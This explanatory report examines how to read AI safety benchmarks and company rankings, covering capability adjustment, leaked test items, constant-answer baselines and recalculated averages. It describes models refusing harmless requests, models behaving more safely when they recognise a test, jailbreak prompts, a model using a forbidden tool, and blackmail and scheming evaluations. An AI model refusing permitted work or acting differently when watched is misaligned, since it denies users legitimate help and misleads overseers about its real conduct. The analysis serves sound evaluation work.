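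The hospital calculation can also limit claims about developers. The residuals on R-Judge have a standard deviation of about 8 points on a 100-point scale. If the effect of effort on scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, it would explain (3/8)², or 14%, of the variance. An analyst who attributes most of the residual variance to effort has to believe that differences in effort typically shift scores by more than 5.7 points.

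### Refusing harmless requests

A model can score well on refusing harmful requests just by refusing many requests. XSTest checks for this with harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. In Wang and colleagues' audit, Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of these harmless questions and o3-mini refused 30%, while no other model refused more than 15%. Every model refused at least 83% of XSTest's openly harmful questions, so the models differed much more on the harmless ones.

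Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini came second and fourth of the 18 models on AgentHarm, which counts refusals of harmful tasks as safe. Their tendency to refuse may have raised their scores, but it doesn't explain the ranking as a whole. Across 17 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and refusing harmless questions was −0.01 after adjustment for capability, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

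A developer can produce excessive refusal with little skill, by training a model to decline anything that mentions weapons or drugs. Reporting refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests reveals it. Suppose Alder's model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while Birch's refuses 90% and 5%. On harmful requests alone, Alder leads by 5 points. But if the score is the average share of correct decisions on the two kinds of request, Birch leads 92.5% to 77.5%.

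### Copied behaviour and leaked tests

Part of a model's good behaviour may come from another company's work. A developer can send thousands of harmful requests to a rival's model, collect the refusals and train its own model on them. The technique is familiar in research. *Mitigating Safety Tax* describes one project, RealSafe-R1, that builds its safety training data by filtering the output of an existing reasoning model. If Cedar trained its model on refusals from Birch's, Cedar's adjusted score would rise largely because of Birch's effort. Outsiders can rarely tell how often this happens, because few developers publish their training data.

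Benchmark leakage, where a model's training includes the test items or close copies of them, can have the same effect without making the model safer in general. Wang and colleagues ran AgentHarm on its public test items, which any developer could have collected on purpose or by accident. Their jailbreak test also used published prompts, three in all. Half the models had a perfect score on one of them, a well-known role-play prompt. The models' developers may have trained against that prompt, but the other two may also be harder to resist.

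New, unpublished test items can reveal the problem if they are as hard as the public ones for models that never saw either set. The analyst can check this with models released before the benchmark existed. Suppose Alder's model scores 92% on the public items and 80% on the unpublished ones, while Birch's scores 86% and 84%. Alder leads by 6 points on the public items but trails by 4 on the unpublished ones.

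### Recognising a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Its score then mixes two kinds of conduct:

observed score = share recognised × score when it recognises the test + share not recognised × score when it doesn't

Suppose every model behaves safely 70% of the time in ordinary use and 100% of the time when it recognises a test. A weak model that recognises 10% of test items scores 73%, and a strong one that recognises 60% scores 88%. The strong model looks 15 points safer, although both are equally safe in ordinary use.

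Models may well get better at recognizing tests as they become more capable. *From Hallucination to Scheming* counts awareness of one's situation among the skills that planned deception requires, and noticing the artificial details of a test takes similar skill. If recognition does grow with capability, adjusting for capability removes the part of the advantage that is typical of strong models, but a developer whose models are unusually good at spotting tests for their capability keeps an undeserved lead. The adjustment also doesn't correct the raw 88%, which still overstates how safely the model behaves in ordinary use.

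*PropensityBench* provides indirect evidence that a model's conduct can depend on surface cues, since o4-mini used a forbidden tool far more often when the tool had an innocent-sounding name. The original name may have revealed that the scenario was a test, or it may only have reminded the model that the tool was dangerous. Wang and colleagues' blackmail scenarios are fictional, and it is unclear how much their results depend on models believing the scenarios are real.

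Evaluators can check this by giving a model the same decision in an obvious test and in a realistic copy of ordinary work, then comparing the results. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested is easier, but a model that is trying to look safe might not answer truthfully.

### Effort, skill and culture

Even a perfect measurement of what safety training achieved would not show how hard the developer tried. Alder might have 20 people who each add 0.4 points, and Birch 10 people who each add 0.8. Both would gain 8 points, but Alder would have made twice the effort with half the skill. The research on the safety tax suggests such differences in skill are realistic, since one training method can preserve abilities that another damages. A customer has reason to prefer skill, while someone who asks which company takes safety seriously may care more about effort.

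A developer's culture is even harder to infer from a score. A developer may discover shortly before release that its model fails a popular jailbreak test, and spend a week training it to refuse those prompts. Its model may then score as well on that test as one from a company that spent a year making its models robust. Such a narrow fix should help much less on related tests, so a high adjusted score on one benchmark and ordinary scores on similar ones would be a warning sign.

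Developers can also change a model after release without renaming it. Wang and colleagues caution that outsiders can't fully control which version answers their requests. A safety score therefore describes the version tested on a particular date, and a second test months later may measure a patch the developer made in response to the first.

An improvement over time is no stronger evidence of a better culture. Hogan and colleagues found that the share of deaths that were avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012/13, but they treat better care as only one of five possible reasons. The other four are that the later patients had more recorded illnesses, the wording of a question had changed, and the doctors who reviewed the records probably knew more about do-not-resuscitate orders and may have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues. A developer's rising safety score needs the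 same scrutiny, because the test items, the grading model or the software around the tested model may have changed.

Evidence about a company's safety culture comes mostly from decisions that put the company at a disadvantage. For example, it might delay a release after a bad test result, publish results that make it look worse than its rivals, or keep its safety staff when it cuts other costs. One such decision is weak evidence, but a long record of them is better evidence of the company's priorities than a few points on a benchmark.

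### Designs that would measure effort better

An ablation removes one part of a model's training and leaves the rest unchanged. If a developer trains two copies of a model, one with its safety data and one without, the difference in their safety scores measures what those data contributed. This comparison doesn't use a trend line, so over-adjustment can't occur. Training a frontier model twice is expensive, but a developer could run the ablation on a smaller model or on only the last stage of training. Outsiders would need either the developer's cooperation or an auditor with access to its systems.

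Exchanging training methods would separate skill from the underlying model. These invented scores come from applying each developer's safety training to both developers' models:

| | Alder's safety training | Birch's safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's model | 70 | 74 |
| Birch's model | 80 | 84 |

Birch's training adds 4 points more than the other company's on either model. The other 10 points of the 14-point gap between the two companies' own products come from Birch's model. Rivals are unlikely to exchange training data, but an independent laboratory could do the experiment if both companies gave it access.

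Records of safety spending and staffing would measure effort itself. An analyst could then fit

score = constant + b × capability + c × safety spending + error

and estimate how much spending adds at a given level of capability. This works only if spending and capability don't rise in perfect step. In the example with Alder, Birch and Cedar, effort is always exactly half of capability, and even perfect accounts couldn't separate the two. The analyst needs developers that spend unusually much or little for their capability.

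Sudden changes in spending are also informative. Suppose one developer loses half its safety staff for reasons unrelated to its models, and its next model's score falls by 6 points while the scores of similar developers rise by 2. This suggests that losing the staff lowered the score by 8 points, provided that the developers' scores would otherwise have followed the same trend.

The accounts would have to come from someone independent who applies one definition of safety work to every company. Otherwise, developers could count customer support or general quality testing as safety spending, and the comparison would have the same problem as one between hospitals that record illnesses differently. Spending also doesn't measure what a company achieved, so it is most useful together with an ablation.

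Hogan and colleagues recommend reviewing individual deaths to find ways of improving care, and investigators could study AI incidents the same way. For each incident, they would ask whether the developer knew of the danger, whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, and what the company did next. Reviewers differ in such judgments, and Hogan and colleagues estimate that high reliability would take at least five reviewers per case. That is expensive but feasible for a small number of serious incidents.

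### Should the public care about adjusted scores at all?

People affected by AI systems may reasonably object that they care about how much harm the systems do, not how hard the developers tried to prevent it. Suppose Birch's strong model gives harmful help in 10% of attempts, when 14% is typical for models of its capability, and Alder's weaker model does so in 6%, when 5% is typical. Birch's model is 4 points safer than expected and Alder's is 1 point less safe. But if each model receives a million attempts, Birch's gives harmful help 100,000 times and Alder's 60,000 times. If Birch's model also makes each attacker twice as effective as Alder's does, it causes more than three times as much harm in total.

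The comparison with hospitals supports this objection. Adjusting hospitals' results for patients' risk is fair because hospitals don't make their patients old or ill, and a patient's condition is the same whichever hospital they choose. But a developer decides how capable its model will be, so an assessment of total risk should include capability.

The differential progress that Ren and colleagues want from safety research is a different matter, and an adjusted score is an attempt to measure it. Disagreements about whether to adjust often come from people asking different questions, so a published figure should state which one it answers:

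| Figure | Question |
|---|---|
| Raw safety score | How safely did this model behave on this test? |
| Harm rate weighted by severity and amount of use | How much harm might this model do? |
| Adjusted score | Did this model do better than others of similar measured capability? |
| Developer difference | Do one company's models tend to do better than expected compared with another's? |
| Within-developer slope | Do a company's more capable models score higher or lower than its weaker ones? |
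| Ablation | How much did this part of the training change the model's safety? |
| Audited spending and staffing | How much did the company put into safety work? |
| Record of costly decisions | What does the company do when safety conflicts with speed or profit? |

A regulator trying to predict how safe a developer's next model will be needs more than one of these figures. On a benchmark where scores fall as capability rises, the developer can keep its lead over equally capable rival models even if its new model is less safe than the one it replaces.

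## Checking a published safety ranking or claim

Most readers see safety benchmarks only in a company rating or a developer's announcement. They rarely have the data to adjust the scores for capability, but they can learn a lot from the published table and the publisher's description of its method.

### How public ratings use benchmarks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades in the domains they know, with no fixed weight for any indicator. The institute averages their grades in each domain, then averages the domains to get an overall grade.

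Model benchmarks provide four of the nine indicators in a domain called Current Harms. They are HELM Safety, AIR-Bench (refusal of requests in 314 risk categories), TrustLLM (truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other traits) and the safety tests on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. If an expert weighted the nine indicators equally, the four benchmarks would make up 4/9 of the domain's one-sixth share of the overall grade, or about 7%. A good benchmark result therefore raises a company's overall grade only slightly. Alibaba's model has the highest HELM Safety average, but the company gets a C− for Current Harms and a D− overall.

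The Future of Life Institute does not describe any adjustment for capability in its method. The experts could adjust for it when they weigh the evidence, but the benchmark sheets they receive contain no capability scores.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an unweighted average of five tests, each scored from 0 to 1. HarmBench contains harmful requests, SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 blunt ones, and AnthropicRedTeam contains conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. BBQ tests for social bias and requires an exact match with the right answer, while two language models judge the replies on the other four tests. *HELM Safety* describes no adjustment for capability. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding evaluations on 1 June 2026, the day after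 the Future of Life Institute retrieved HELM's scores, so newer models won't appear on the leaderboard.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, has a dashboard that averages six tests into a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that the non-profit tests the models itself, which makes the results easier to compare. The dashboard also has separate capability indexes for text and vision. The newsletter doesn't describe any adjustment of the Risk Index for either, but readers can compare them side by side.

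AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades models in words. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" and that models were less safe under adversarial prompts. Such grades are hard to adjust for capability because two models with the same grade can have different rates of unsafe replies. To make that adjustment, a reader would need those rates and a capability score for each model.

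### Recalculating the average

A published average can hide a missing result. In the Future of Life Institute's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a HELM Safety average of 0.87 and a BBQ score of 0.00. The average of its five scores is 0.70, so the published average must exclude BBQ. Mistral Large's average, however, includes its BBQ score of 0.14. The last two columns below are new, calculated from the Institute's rounded scores, and the bottom row is a hypothetical program that refuses every request.

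| Model | Published average | All five tests | Without BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Refuses everything | – | 0.70 | 0.88 |

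Each BBQ question has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33. Scores of 0.00 and 0.14 probably reflect replies in the wrong format rather than extreme bias. That is a good reason to leave out Gemini's result, but a fair comparison would then leave out BBQ for every model, which would move Gemini from joint fourth to sixth of the eight models. If its BBQ score of zero were counted instead, it would rank seventh.

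The Center for AI Safety's scores have a similar gap. Alibaba's Qwen has no result on Agent Red Teaming, a test of resistance to attacks, so its Risk Index of 56.3 is the average of five tests instead of six. That puts it just ahead of Gemini, which has a Risk Index of 57.7. To stay ahead with all six tests, Qwen would have needed a score below 64.5 on the missing one, and only the Claude and GPT models scored that low.

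Meta's Muse Spark has no result on any of the four benchmarks, so Meta's D− for Current Harms must come from the other five indicators, such as privacy and military use.

Recalculating scores can also reveal errors. Gemini's overall AIR-Bench score is 0.77, but its scores in the four risk areas range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than every number that went into it, so at least one of these figures is wrong or covers different tests.

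Results can also be missing because a judge model fails to grade some replies. When Kaiyom and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade one model's replies to HarmBench, it graded only 72.8% of them, mostly because it refused to assess harmful text. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are harmful and the judge declines to grade 27 of those 40. If the evaluator drops the ungraded replies, the measured harmful share falls from 40% to 18% (13 of 73). Kaiyom and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges partly because both rarely failed to grade a reply.

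### Would a constant answer score well?

A program that gives the same answer to everything has no judgment at all, so its score is a useful baseline. R-Judge's headline metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, so its recall is 1. Its verdicts are correct whenever a record is in fact unsafe, so its precision is π. Substituting these values gives

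F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, this gives the constant answer a score of 0.690, which beat five of the 21 models in Wang and colleagues' audit. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. The constant answer's score rises with the share of unsafe records and would be 0.947 if 90% were unsafe.

The same check works on HELM Safety. Three of its five tests contain only harmful requests or attacks, so a program that refused everything would score about 1.00 on each. It would score 0.50 on XSTest if half of that test's prompts are harmless, and 0 on BBQ because its refusals would match none of the answers. Its average would be 0.70, higher than Mistral Large's. Without BBQ, its average would be 0.88, slightly ahead of Gemini's. On AIR-Bench, where the score is the share of improper requests that a model refuses, the program would score 1.00 and beat every model in the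 table.

Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the highest AIR-Bench score of the real models, 0.94, but its XSTest score of 0.46 is about what a model would get by refusing every prompt. This suggests excessive refusal, but GLM also has the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, where refusals count as safe, so the cause may be something else, such as empty replies. A reader would have to look at the replies to find out.

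One test on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A program that always answered "I don't know" with 0% confidence would get a perfect score.

### Which way does each test move with capability?

The Future of Life Institute says it uses the dashboard's six tests because of their "low correlation with general capabilities", and cites the 2024 study of safetywashing by Ren and colleagues. It gives no correlation figures and doesn't say which models were compared. Most of the six tests are newer than that study, so the study can't have measured their correlations. In the paper that introduced MASK, one of the newer tests, honesty had a clearly negative correlation with training compute, so including MASK puts developers of more capable models at a disadvantage.

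The confidence test may favour capable models. Suppose two models always say they are 90% sure, but one answers 45% of the questions correctly and the other 15%. Their calibration errors are 45 and 75 points, although they express the same confidence. In the published table, the errors range from 28.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 80.5 for Mistral Large, and differences in accuracy could account for much of that range.

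For some tests, readers first have to work out what the score measures. The Center for AI Safety says its virology test measures how useful a model is for answering questions that could help with both medicine and weapons, while the Future of Life Institute describes the same test as a refusal rate. Usefulness should grow with capability because it requires knowledge of virology, which a model doesn't need in order to refuse. DeepSeek's and Mistral's models both have the worst possible score of 100, which suggests the test counts questions answered, whether or not the answers are right.

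TrustLLM includes truthfulness, ethics and robustness, and benchmarks for all three have correlated strongly with capability in the past. HELM Safety draws on the full set of BBQ questions, so its BBQ score still includes the disambiguated reading questions that Google DeepMind had reported as a safety metric by 2024.

If a publisher doesn't report the correlation, an outsider can sometimes compute it. The *SimpleSafetyTests* page on AIMS, a Stanford site that collects benchmark results, covers 81 models from the HELM Safety leaderboard. Anyone with capability scores for those models could calculate a rank correlation. But AIMS marks the test as saturated, so even a high correlation would reflect small differences between the leading models. HELM Safety still gives SimpleSafetyTests the same weight as its four other tests.

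### Are the models comparable?

A reader can also compare two models of similar capability in a published ranking. When the Center for AI Safety launched its dashboard, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both capability indexes and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second. On the Risk Index, Claude ranked first and Gemini ninth. A small difference in capability is unlikely to explain such a large difference in safety, so this comparison is better evidence about the two models than the full ranking is.

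The Future of Life Institute uses one flagship model per company in its benchmark tables, but results can vary a lot within a company. On HarmBench, where higher scores are safer, Kaiyom and colleagues found that the small Llama 3 8B scored 0.727 and the larger Llama 3 70B scored 0.640. With attack text added to the requests, the scores fell to 0.630 and 0.483. Meta would have looked safer if a comparison had used the 8B, its weaker model.

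A single company grade may also cover several versions of a model. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on xAI covers outside testing for Grok 4.1, protection against harmful retraining for Grok 4.2, and benchmarks for Grok 4.3. A reader who wants to know about one model can't rely on the company's grade alone.

Some rankings also depend on a company's popularity. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of replies to American teenagers with mental-health problems, and combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each product. In conversations about suicide attempts, they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. But both models gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases, and the estimates assume that ChatGPT has about 20 times as many of these conversations as Claude. Per conversation, the estimated harm is about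 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, which reverses the order. The total is useful for deciding where to act first, but it is weak evidence of which company trained its model more carefully.

### A claim from a system card

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Developers often claim there that outside experts tested the model before release. For GPT-5.5, the Future of Life Institute summarises the evidence from the system card and OpenAI's answers to a survey. The testers included Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and deception; SecureBio, which tested biological capabilities; and government institutes in the United States and Britain.

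This claim is about a process and contains no score, so it has no capability correlation to check. The other questions still apply:

- **Which model?** Testers had access to early versions of GPT-5.5 and to the final candidates. The list of testers also includes METR, which studies what AI agents can do on their own, but with a note that its work was not directly on GPT-5.5.
- **When?** The outside tests finished after OpenAI had already deployed the model widely inside the company. Meta reports that outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use.
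- **Which results are missing?** OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards include, and testers need its approval to publish results from before the release. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private.
- **Who paid?** OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

The evidence supports the claim that independent organisations tested versions of GPT-5.5. It doesn't show that the model is safer than a rival, because the summary includes no common score and readers can't tell how many unfavourable results remain unpublished.

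Claims with numbers need the capability checks too. Suppose Birch announces that its new model gives harmful help in 2% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 4% for the old one. If Birch made 200 attempts on each model, the new one gave four harmful replies and the old one gave eight. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 1. A larger test might confirm the improvement, but the new model is probably also more capable. If a capability gain of that size usually comes with a 1.5-point improvement on this test, only 0.5 points of the improvement remain after adjusting for capability.

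### What publishers leave out

Benchmark designers often omit information readers need for these checks. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% stated which risks they covered. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Just 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose. Most benchmarks (68%) used single exchanges instead of longer conversations, and 89% used fixed test data, which developers can train on once it is public.

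Yu and colleagues recommend reporting the details needed to repeat a comparison, including the exact model version, the date of access, the settings, the instructions to the model and the version of any judge. Their ten recommendations don't include reporting a benchmark's correlation with capability. Wang and colleagues add that publishers should show both kinds of error, such as harmful requests accepted and harmless ones refused. Publishers who adjust for capability should also say which abilities their capability measure omits.

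The most useful additions to a company ranking would be a capability score for every model, each benchmark's correlation with capability and the panel of models used to calculate it, and the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. Publishers should also report how many replies were invalid or missing and how they counted them. All of this would fit in a short table, and most of it requires no new testing.

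The Future of Life Institute lists provisions on outside testing in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These require large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model. A developer could meet that requirement and still publish a safety score that rises with capability, without mentioning the correlation.
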